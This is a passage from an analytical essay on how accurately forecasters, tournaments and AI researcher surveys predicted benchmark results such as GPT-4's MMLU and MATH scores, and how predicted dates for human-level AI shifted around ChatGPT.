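GPT-4 set the MMLU record. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper, set the MATH record with a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics. The MATH result was at Steinhardt's 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result was at his 66th, so neither should have surprised him much. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had, because it was a little more optimistic and his larger error was underestimating the MMLU score.

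Steinhardt acknowledged that two good forecasts are a small sample. They also weren't independent of the crowd's forecasts, because he had raised his MATH median from 71% to 73% after seeing the Metaculus figure. He was also the judge of any ambiguous MATH result, and the result depended on which training data the rules allowed. OpenAI's researchers had a method that scored about 10 points higher, but they had trained it on data that the rules excluded. A score of 80% would still have been below Steinhardt's 80th percentile of 84%, so counting that method wouldn't have changed the verdict. His reasoning was also fairly accurate. He correctly expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from larger models, but he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data, which improves scores further.

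Metaculus forecasts weren't always too low. The last forecast recorded in Metaculus' *MATH SOTA in 2023-2025* gave a middle 50% range of 70.7% to 79.5% for the best MATH score in June 2023, and the result was just below that range, at 69.6%. Open Philanthropy, which had funded the Hypermind contest, pooled the questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no evidence that the site's users over- or underestimated progress. But that analysis used the predictions as they stood when each question closed, so it is only weak evidence of how well users predicted a year or two ahead. Their longer forecasts were less accurate. In July 2022 they expected a MATH score of 83% in June 2024 and 88% in June 2025, but Barnett's Metaculus question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

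GPT-4's MMLU score was far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave, even though they had been wrong about MMLU in 2022, had money at stake, and had a month longer than Steinhardt, since the new round stayed open until 14 August. Steinhardt had complained in July that their median was too low, because it was below the 74.2% that combining two existing models could achieve. Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% in October 2022, passing their median for June 2023 before ChatGPT came out. The cap on spread may again have contributed to the miss, and the pooled figure may have included old forecasts that nobody had revised. On MATH, their range did include the result.

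What counts as "before GPT-4" is also somewhat unclear, because the model finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release, and OpenAI gave some outsiders early access. At least one person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament described below skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Others with inside knowledge may have made forecasts anyway. The July 2022 forecasts are less likely to have been affected than the autumn ones. A leak would have raised the autumn forecasts, but most of them were too low.

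### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest set of forecasts from 2022 comes from the *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October. About half of the 169 participants were *superforecasters*, generalists who had forecast accurately in past tournaments, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

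Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of discussion, after which everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's mind about the threats to humanity.

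New results seem to have changed forecasts more than arguments did. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, and Minerva reached 50.3% during that stage. They raised their forecasts a good deal by the final stage. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning "to not underestimate future progress". The AI experts' forecasts were higher from the start, perhaps only because they heard about Minerva sooner, and their final median for 2024 was 80%.

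Three years later the organisers could check the forecasts. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils.

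| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

None of these outcomes was a GPT-4 score from March 2023. The short-run questions were set for 2024, and the Olympiad result came in 2025 from systems much stronger than GPT-4. The table is therefore good evidence that both groups underestimated AI over two or three years, but weaker evidence about how much the events of early 2023 should have surprised them.

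The tournament also had a small sample of AI specialists, and Hadshar notes that only five to nine of them answered its questions about when advanced AI would arrive. The experts' advantage over the superforecasters on AI might not hold in a larger sample. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so their low forecasts for AI seem to reflect a mistake specific to AI rather than a general tendency to expect little from new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Their mistake about AI may not have lasted. Median forecasts of several benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly close,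 according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, although they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of computer-security skills.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with a formula that extended the current trend on each question. The typical participant, whether superforecaster or expert, did not beat the formula. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favored the formula, so this doesn't prove that simple extrapolation could have predicted MMLU scores. But some people tried to predict GPT-4 with little more than a fitted curve, and they did fairly well.

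### Predictions from scaling laws

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, McAleese tried to predict its MMLU score using only public information (*GPT-4 Predictions*, 2023). He estimated the model's size, training data and computing power, then used a scaling law to calculate its prediction error, or *loss*, as 1.87. A straight line fitted to the losses and MMLU scores of earlier models gave GPT-4 a predicted score of 79.4%, which would have beaten the record of 75.2%.

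GPT-4 scored 86.4%. McAleese had forecast 79.4%, which he called fairly accurate because it was only 8.1% below the true figure. A reader objected that near the top of a scale, forecasts should be judged by comparing error rates. McAleese had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong and it got 13.6% wrong, so he had predicted about 50% more mistakes than it made. The objection is a good one, because anyone who relies on a model's answers will care about its mistakes, and a model that improves from 98% to 99% makes half as many.

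Much of McAleese's error came from his inputs. He assumed that GPT-4's training took about 5.6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, but Epoch AI later estimated 2.2 × 10²⁵, almost four times as many. On his straight line relating loss to test score, a score of 86.4% corresponds to a loss of 1.85, and an error of about 0.02 in the loss changes the predicted score by seven points. Small mistakes about a model's training can therefore cause large errors in a predicted test score, even when the method is sound. He also expected GPT-4 to handle only text, as Altman had indicated, but it could take images as well.

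McAleese later thought he could have made much the same forecast in early 2021, because most of his data came from 2020 and 2021. If he is right, Hypermind's forecasters overlooked a usable method. But this is hindsight, and in 2021 he would also have had to guess when OpenAI would build such a model and how much it would spend.

OpenAI knew the inputs, and its researchers predicted GPT-4's loss accurately from much smaller models. To predict an ability as well, they turned to HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%. They found that, for a group of problems, the pass rate roughly follows

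−(average of log(pass rate)) = αC⁻ᵏ

where C is the computing power spent on training, and α and k are positive constants that they fitted to smaller models. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the pass rate climbs towards 100%. They sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered their predictions before training had finished, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The predictions were good for five of the groups. On the easiest problems, GPT-4 did worse than they had expected.

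The method predicts how much better a model will become at something small models already do occasionally. It needs a pass rate for the small models, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and used only those that every model could solve at least once in a large number of tries. The method therefore can't predict when a model will first do something that no model has done before, which is the forecast a worried person would most want. OpenAI's report contains no advance predictions for MMLU, the bar exam or the other professional tests, which were the results that most people heard about.

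### How much could the surprise justify?

A person who gave some result a probability of q can multiply their catastrophe estimate by at most 1/q when they learn of it, as the previous section explained. Steinhardt and the XPT groups left the figures needed to calculate this. (McAleese didn't, because he published a single number without a range.)

| Forecast | Probability of a result at least this high | Largest possible multiple |
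|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, MATH, June 2023 | 59% | 1.7 |
| Steinhardt, MMLU, June 2023 | 34% | 2.9 |
| XPT experts, MMLU | 25% | 4 |
| XPT experts, MATH | 21.4% | 4.7 |
| XPT superforecasters, MATH | 9.3% | 10.8 |
| XPT superforecasters, MMLU | 7.2% | 13.9 |

For someone who shared Steinhardt's expectations and started with a 5% estimate of catastrophe, GPT-4's MMLU score could therefore have raised that estimate to at most about 15%. The limit would be 20% with the XPT experts' expectations and 69% with the superforecasters'.

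These limits are generous, because they assume that the result was certain in every world heading for catastrophe. A superforecaster who gave such an MMLU score a 7.2% chance overall and a 14.4% chance in those worlds should only double her estimate of the risk, from 5% to 10%. The MATH and MMLU multiples can't be multiplied together, because the same advances raised both scores.

The XPT groups' limits apply to a later date than March 2023. The superforecasters gave the final MMLU result a 7.2% probability, but nobody recorded what probability they would have given to a score of 86.4% by March 2023. It could be higher or lower than 7.2%, because 86.4% is below the final result but GPT-4 reached it well before the deadline. In August 2023, when GPT-4's scores had been public for months, Metaculus users still gave only a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU record would pass the superforecasters'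 95th percentile, and only a 25% chance for MATH. By then the superforecasters had good reason to think they had been too cautious, but much of the evidence against their forecasts had not yet appeared.

The largest surprise for people who made forecasts in 2021 came before ChatGPT was available outside OpenAI. Minerva's MATH score was above Lifland's 95th percentile, which means he had given a score that high less than a 5% chance. In principle, he could have multiplied his estimate of catastrophe more than twentyfold on 30 June 2022. A forecaster in his position who thought fast progress made catastrophe more likely had a reason to become more worried that July. The MATH result doesn't explain why they would wait until they had used a chatbot in December, and if they had already raised their estimate in July, they couldn't count the same surprise again.

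Hypermind's second-round forecasters had the most reason to be surprised by GPT-4 itself. They had expected a score of 72.5% on MMLU, and its 86.4% was almost outside the range they considered plausible. The Metaculus crowd had much less reason to be surprised. Suppose a user agreed with its MMLU forecast in July 2022, then tripled their estimate of the chance of catastrophe in March 2023 because of GPT-4's score. That user would have to have thought that a score that high was practically certain if catastrophe was going to happen.

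## Did AI researchers foresee what ChatGPT could do?

AI researchers mostly did not foresee what ChatGPT could do. In the summer of 2022, hundreds of them forecast when machines would be able to do 32 specific tasks. They predicted that several tasks ChatGPT could do a few months later were still four to ten years away. Forecasts from researchers who had answered the same questions in 2016 looked much more accurate, though partly because of how people later scored them. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, asked again in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecasts had changed surprisingly little.

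### How the surveys worked

Katja Grace, who came up with the boat-and-waterfall example, led all three surveys. Each went to people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 results, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) the 2022 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) the 2023 results.

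| Survey | Whom it invited | When they answered | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | May and June 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | About 4,271 authors from the same two conferences | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six venues | 11 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |

The 2022 survey closed almost four months before ChatGPT came out, and the 2023 survey opened seven months after GPT-4. They therefore allow a before-and-after comparison, though most of the respondents were different people. The 2023 survey drew on four extra venues, but respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

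A low response rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts included little about the survey's content in the invitations, and in 2023 it paid respondents $50. Even so, researchers at companies were only 61% as likely to respond that year as the average person invited. If the same was true in 2022, the survey missed some of the people most likely to have known about GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022.

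The 32 tasks range from folding laundry and winning at the video game Angry Birds to writing a high-school history essay and proving publishable theorems. The surveys asked when each would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Each person forecast only some of the tasks. In 2023 each person got four, so about 250 people forecast each task, but in 2016 some tasks had as few as 24 forecasters. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes, so its answers are much closer to first impressions than the forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are.

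AI Impacts asked half the respondents in how many years a task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the *fixed-probabilities* question). It asked the other half how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the *fixed-years* question). Someone with a settled view should give matching answers to both, but the fixed-years question reliably produces later dates. In 2016, for example, the fixed-probabilities group gave AI an even chance of sorting unfamiliar images into classes by 2020, while the fixed-years group gave it an even chance by 2026.

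Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through each person's three points, which gives a probability Fᵢ(t) that person i assigns to the task being feasible within t years. They then average the curves of all n people,

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and take as the group's forecast the time at which F(t) reaches 50%. This combines the two kinds of question with equal weight. Nobody knows which kind gives more accurate dates, so averaging them is a reasonable compromise, but it means that "what researchers predicted" can differ by several years depending on which answers one uses.

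### Was the 2016 panel as accurate as it looked?

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared the forecasts with what AI systems had done by then. The 2016 panel's forecasts seemed remarkably accurate. By his count, six tasks came earlier than the panel's median date and six came later. Only Angry Birds fell outside the panel's range. Researchers had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by then, and it had not. The most striking success was the history essay, which the panel had predicted for 2023, the year Alexander thought AI achieved it.

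That success depends on which answers one uses. Alexander used the median reply to the fixed-probabilities question, which was seven years, but the combined forecast that Grace and colleagues published in 2017 was 9.6 years, or 2026. Only 42 of the 352 respondents forecast the essay task, and Alexander's date comes only from those of the 42 who got one version of the question.

On the combined dates, at least seven of the eleven tasks that Alexander marks as achieved came roughly two or more years early. They include writing simple Python programs, transcribing noisy speech and answering open-ended questions. The tasks clearly overdue by mid-2023 were folding laundry and three tests of game-playing. So the 2016 panel probably underestimated progress with language and overestimated it with robots and games. These two errors roughly cancel in a simple count of early and late tasks.

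It is also hard to say whether AI has "achieved" some of the tasks. Alexander describes his grading as subjective and mentions three judges, without naming them or giving their reasons. He also grades two tasks inconsistently: transcribing speech as well as a person, and turning a short video into a convincing view from another angle. He counts both as achieved when he scores the 2016 panel but not when he scores the 2022 panel. If he had left both out of the earlier table as well, the 2016 panel would have had four early tasks and six late ones.

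Another analyst scored the same 2016 forecasts in February 2023 and judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The panel's answers implied about nine. The analyst also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The panel scored 0.21, only a little better than always saying 50%. It would have scored 0.26 if every predicted date had been 50% further away, and 0.29 if every date had been a third closer, so the panel's dates as a whole were neither much too late nor much too early.

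This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the analyst also used only the fixed-probabilities answers. The two scorings weren't independent either, since Alexander commented on the earlier one and persuaded the analyst to change two verdicts. They still differed on the essay, which the analyst marked as not achieved, partly because a high-school teacher had graded two of ChatGPT's history essays as below average. Both the date and the result of the 2016 panel's best-known success are therefore disputed.

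### What the 2022 panel got wrong

The researchers who answered in 2022 had six more years of evidence, but their forecasts were far less accurate. Alexander counts nine tasks that AI had achieved by June 2023, and the 2022 panel had expected all nine to take longer. It had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being achieved as early as they were.

AI could already do some of the tasks in the 2022 survey. The program Pluribus had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but the 2022 panel expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. By Alexander's scoring, AI could sort unfamiliar images into classes and write simple Python programs by 2021, but the panel expected both in 2025. AI Impacts kept these tasks so that the survey would match the 2016 survey.

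Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a solved problem and taken the question to mean something harder. Alexander checked this with five tasks that his judges thought no system had done before ChatGPT. The table shows the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question, in years from the date of each survey.

| Task | 2016 panel | 2022 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Sort far longer lists of numbers than any it trained on | 5 | 5 |
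| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 5 | 4.5 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 10 | 5 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 10 | 10 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a computer game | 10 | 9 |

Alexander says the right answer in 2022 was about three months. The panel was even further off under the survey's definition of "feasible", which makes the right answer zero. ChatGPT's underlying model had finished training early that year, so OpenAI could already have built a system to do these things within a year.

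Under the same definition, a forecast isn't necessarily wrong just because nobody had reached the milestone by the predicted date. No leading laboratory seems to have tried seriously to win at Angry Birds, so the fact that no program had beaten the best players doesn't show that the task was infeasible. Counting only public achievements will tend to make researchers look too optimistic.

It is debatable whether ChatGPT met all five. The list-sorting task calls for a network that learns an efficient method for itself, and a member of AI Impacts argued that language models don't qualify. Both kinds of factual question require the system to find its answers on the internet, which ChatGPT couldn't search when it came out. But Microsoft's Bing chatbot could by February 2023, so a strict judge would move the date by only a few months, while the panel's forecast was off by years.

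The game-explanation task has a problem that matters more for the debunking charge. It requires an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", and ChatGPT can produce one whether or not the explanation describes why the machine made its moves. Someone could therefore give ChatGPT a pass for the same fluency that critics say misleads people. The task about questions with no definite answer has some of the same weakness, but MATH and MMLU scores don't, because those tests have answer keys. This makes the survey weaker evidence of surprise than the benchmark forecasts, although its Python and poker tasks don't depend on a reader's impression.

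The 2022 panel was also bad at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. The correlation between the order it expected and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It expected Angry Birds to be first. The 2016 panel did better. When the February 2023 analyst randomly shuffled that panel's dates among the tasks, the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31, though this was a single shuffle.

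### Did researchers always say "five to ten years"?

Alexander suggests that respondents weren't really calculating dates. People have long said that fusion power is always thirty years away, and Charles Platt made a similar observation about forecasts of advanced AI. Someone who thinks a task is hard but not hopeless might say "six years" in any year. If AI then achieves it in 2023, people who gave that answer in 2016 will seem to have predicted much better than those who gave it in 2022, although both groups reasoned in the same way.

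Between 2016 and 2022, every predicted date would have moved six years later if respondents always thought a task was the same number of years away, and none would have moved if they had learned nothing that changed their minds about the dates. The median task moved three years later, halfway between the two. The average shift was only about one year later, because respondents moved a few dates much earlier. They brought forward publishable theorems by 29 years, success in the Putnam mathematics competition by 24, and a bestselling novel by 14.

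The pattern of the answers suggests a slightly different explanation. In 2016 the median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. In 2022 it was exactly five years for 16 of them. Researchers were using round numbers, as people do when they haven't thought much about a question, but the usual number had halved, so they had noticed that AI was advancing. They seldom went below about three years, though, and Angry Birds was the only task with a shorter median in 2022. Tasks that had seemed five years away in 2016 therefore had little room to fall, and many of them stayed at five.

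A survey from late 2019 is also evidence against the idea that researchers always predict milestones the same number of years ahead. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that forecasts for several near-term milestones had shortened since 2016, though the comparison is rough because the survey reworded many questions.

But Alexander's suggestion fits the tasks that matter most here. For four of the five tasks that ChatGPT met, the 2022 panel predicted almost the same number of years to wait as the 2016 panel, even though OpenAI had released GPT-2 and GPT-3 in between. Most researchers at these conferences don't work on language models, and many may not have followed them closely. A panel that didn't know about a famous poker result from 2019 could easily have missed what GPT-3 could do in 2020. For researchers who had missed it, ChatGPT's release was partly news about what language models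 could already do.

That news could justify a fairly large update. Because the panel had given eight of the nine results less than a 10% chance, the ceiling would allow its members to raise their catastrophe estimates more than tenfold. That is only an upper limit, and a researcher who learned of the poker result in 2023 was catching up on four-year-old evidence. But AI researchers had not foreseen ChatGPT's abilities, so they still had something to learn from them.

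### How much did the forecasts move after ChatGPT?

By October 2023, the combined forecast had moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. Grace and colleagues report in their 2024 paper that the average date came forward by 1.0 year. Because about 14 months had passed between the surveys, the average task now seemed a little over two years closer than it had in 2022. If researchers had given the same number of years in both surveys, their dates would have moved more than a year later, so they had responded to something.

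Was one year enough? The nine tasks that Alexander marks as achieved give a rough standard. Suppose the 2023 respondents had said "now" for those nine and left the dates of the other 23 alone. Using the 2022 medians, the corrections add up to 38.5 years. Spread over all 32 tasks, that is

38.5 / 32 ≈ 1.2 years

Recognising what AI could already do would therefore have moved the average slightly more than it actually moved, even if no one had expected the remaining tasks to come sooner. The comparison mixes Alexander's medians with forecasts that combine both versions of the question, and a stricter judge would count fewer than nine achievements. Still, the change does not look like an overreaction.

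The small average change across the 32 tasks could hide a sensible change in the forecasts about language. Many of the tasks involve robots or games, on which progress had been slower than the 2016 panel expected, and ChatGPT was arguably no reason to expect robots to fold laundry sooner. Grace and colleagues tested each task separately, using the fixed-probabilities answers, and found a statistically significant change for seven of the 32, all toward earlier dates. Chance alone would produce one or two significant changes. The forecast date for giving good answers to questions with no definite answer moved about five years earlier, and the date for writing a bestseller about six.

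This defence only partly works. Of the five tasks in the table, the changes were significant for only two, the open-ended factual questions and the questions with no definite answer. The researchers could not detect a change for the other three, or for the history essay or poker. Yet the date for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres moved significantly, by about three and a half years. Chatbots have little to do with a robot's running speed, so some of the movement may reflect a general feeling that AI was speeding up, or progress in robotics that the survey didn't ask about.

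Experts do not seem to have overcorrected later either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a panel that forecast the best score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. Like the 2022 panel, these experts underestimated progress, though they were different people answering a different question.

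In 2023, AI researchers' forecasts for particular tasks were about a year earlier on average than in 2022, and they hardly changed for several tasks that ChatGPT could arguably already do. If ChatGPT's fluent conversation had led researchers to exaggerate what machines could do, these forecasts should have become much earlier, especially for answering questions and writing essays. Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, changed much more. The 2023 respondents expected it 13 years earlier than the 2022 respondents had.

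## Did predicted dates for human-level AI move before ChatGPT or after it?

Metaculus forecasters made their biggest cuts to the predicted date of human-level AI in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and smaller ones afterwards. Surveyed AI researchers moved later: their predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had barely changed by summer 2022, but was 13 years earlier by October 2023. ChatGPT can't have caused the cuts made before its release, so the debunking charge can explain only part of the Metaculus shift, though the timing doesn't rule it out for the researchers.

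### What Metaculus asked

Metaculus's two most popular AI questions are about when somebody will announce a system with a broad range of human abilities, often called *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). They are usually called the weak and the strong question. The weak one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 18 January 2020. A reader quoted its criteria in a comment on Leong's forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). A single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, at the standard of a chatbot award called the Loebner Silver Prize. It must also score 90% on sentences that are ambiguous without common sense, and reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using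 images of the pages. The same system must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The strong question also includes a Turing test. As Alexander describes it, the system must build a Lego set, program well enough to pass a job interview, and match experts' answers in every field.

Neither question is about HLMI. A machine could meet all four of the weak criteria and still be unable to do most jobs. The weak date also depends on whether anyone wants to build one system that both converses and plays an Atari game. But both questions include a Turing test, so fluent conversation is part of what forecasters had to predict. ChatGPT's fluency was therefore relevant evidence for bringing the weak date forward, though fluency alone was not relevant evidence for raising a catastrophe estimate.

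The forecasts deserve only moderate trust. A commenter on Leong's post scored Metaculus users' pooled answers to yes-or-no questions about AI. A year before the answers were known, the pooled forecasts had a Brier score of 0.254, about the same as always answering 50%. Metaculus's version, which gives more weight to users with good records, scored 0.107. Both figures come from just 13 questions.

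### The dates from 2020 to March 2023

People recorded the medians on blogs and forums as they changed, so the series can be reconstructed. The median is the date by which forecasters collectively thought the event as likely as not. Alexander says the median for the weak question began at 2055 and fell to about 2033 after GPT-3. In April 2022, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported a sudden drop to 2036, and commenters added the earlier low and high points. *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) recorded the median several times that year, and Hadshar gives it for 31 October 2022.

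| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI | Approximate wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2055 | 35 |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 |
| Early April 2022 | 2042 | 20 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 14 |
| 20 April 2022 | February 2032 | 10 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | 6.5 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 5.5 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | 5 |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | A little over 2 |

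Alexander wrote in June 2023 that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had affected the weak question very much. He is right in calendar years, since the median fell about 19 years between October 2021 and the end of October 2022, and only about three more by late March 2023. But those three years more than halved the remaining wait, and only five months of that reduction came from time passing. The later fall was therefore not negligible, though the fall before ChatGPT was larger by both measures and divided the wait by almost five.

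ChatGPT had been out for nine days when the blogger took the December reading, and he thought it had moved the date little, if at all. Most of the drop after ChatGPT's release therefore came between 9 December and 24 March, which included Bing's strange conversations and the release of GPT-4. The March reading came ten days after the release of GPT-4, which could take images as input, an ability that bore directly on the SAT criterion. We can't tell from the two readings how much of the drop came from the test scores and how much from people chatting with the models. By 2025, Metaculus users had moved the median date back to May 2027.

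Alexander also says the weak and strong questions moved more or less together, but the strong one clearly moved after ChatGPT. Its median was 2045 on 20 April 2022, according to a reply to Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*. It was 2040 on 31 October and about 2033 the following March, a drop of about seven years in under five months. The median had fallen further before ChatGPT, though. One team in the XPT, which ended that October, noted that it had dropped 15 years in recent months, to 2042. That implies a starting point of about 2057, and so a fall of about 17 years before ChatGPT.

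The seven-year change is modest compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In April 2022, the middle half of their forecast for the strong question spanned 35 years, from 2032 to 2067.

It is also easy to read too much into the slope. A commenter on Leong's March 2023 post fitted a straight line to the strong question's history and found the predicted date moving 5.5 years earlier each year, which would bring AGI in October 2025. When he used only the predictions since the start of 2022, the date moved 16 years earlier each year, which would bring AGI on October 31, 2023. Another reader saw in the same plot one steep drop in early 2022, then a fairly flat and noisy stretch.

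The Metaculus forecasts were also inconsistent with each other. In March 2023 the medians for the two questions were about eight years apart, yet users elsewhere on the site predicted only 42.6 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, which should be harder to build than the AI described in either question.

### Why the dates fell in spring 2022

Many forecasters said they changed their predicted dates because of a paper Google published in April 2022 on a language model called PaLM. PaLM's design was much like GPT-3's, but Google trained it with more computing power, and it did better, as earlier scaling laws implied it should. One forecaster whom Alexander quotes concluded that Google could now turn money into better models almost automatically, without waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Another said the results were predictable but still removed uncertainty, because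 GPT-3 had only suggested that the scaling law would hold and PaLM confirmed it.

A result that forecasters half expected can justify moving a predicted date ten years earlier. Suppose a forecaster whose median was 2042 gave a 30% chance to weakly general AI by 2032. Moving the median to 2032 means raising that 30% to 50%, a factor of about 1.7. The ceiling of 1/q allows this as long as q, the probability the forecaster had given the new results, was no more than 60%. Modest surprises can therefore move a median by many years when someone's probability is spread thinly over several decades.

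In May, DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. The weak question requires one system that can do very different tasks, and Gato suggested that researchers were interested in building one, though it wasn't especially good at conversation. By 19 June the median date was another three years earlier. One of the XPT teams wrote that Gato and other new models had surprised many observers, including the Metaculus community.

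In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), written within days of the first fall, Alexander wondered whether alarm had spread through a small community and moved the forecast. He also listed PaLM, DeepMind's Chinchilla and the image generator DALL-E 2 as possible causes, but said that none seemed a bigger advance than GPT-3. Early that month, he noted, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long worked on preventing dangerous AI, had written that he now expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. Yudkowsky posted this on LessWrong, a forum that many Metaculus forecasters read. Alexander admitted to some panic of his own. Yudkowsky's post contained little that was new about dates, so if it did lead forecasters to predict earlier ones, they were responding more to its tone than to any evidence.

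Some of the movement may have come from new forecasters joining rather than earlier ones changing their minds. Commenters on Leong's 2022 post noticed that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If the news had drawn in people who already expected AGI soon, the median would have fallen even if every earlier forecast had stayed the same.

The fall also reversed an earlier rise. Forecasters had predicted 2032 in August 2020, drifted to 2047 over the next fourteen months, and then came back. One commenter guessed that they had grown doubtful because GPT-4 hadn't appeared. Alexander thinks they overreacted to GPT-3, then added 15 years back "for approximately no reason". A forecaster in Metaculus's top 100 said the community's dates had been wildly out of line with progress before the fall and perhaps still were. If so, the fall in spring 2022 was largely a correction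 of an old mistake. It is also unclear when the fall began. A commenter who examined the strong question thought its dates started getting earlier around December 2021, before PaLM, Chinchilla or Gato, but another replied that the data were too noisy to pick out a month.

I think Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, best explained why predicted dates tend to move around the time of major events. He wrote that some updates come from thinking through the arguments more carefully, but that people tend to do this thinking after a "splashy" event, because it prompts them to revisit and discuss their forecasts. He was describing his own experience, as he hadn't forecast on the question for two years before returning to it in April and May 2022. He shortened his date mainly because he tried to model the problem again.

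His remark weakens the timing test in both directions. The 2022 fall shows that forecasters could change their dates dramatically without ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that PaLM was the evidence that convinced them, or that fear had no part in it. Someone who shortened their timeline in December 2022 may have been prompted by the chatbot to do some overdue thinking. To tell, we would need to know what forecasters were thinking about, which we can't learn from a median.

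### The surveyed researchers moved later

The AI Impacts surveys asked about human-level performance in two ways. The HLMI question is about tasks. The other is about *full automation of labour*, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Grace and colleagues report these combined forecasts:

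| Milestone and probability | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier in those fourteen months, but 26 of those years reversed a strange shift later between 2016 and 2022. Only 97 people answered the full automation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, compared with 774 in 2023, so the 2016 and 2022 dates are much less certain.

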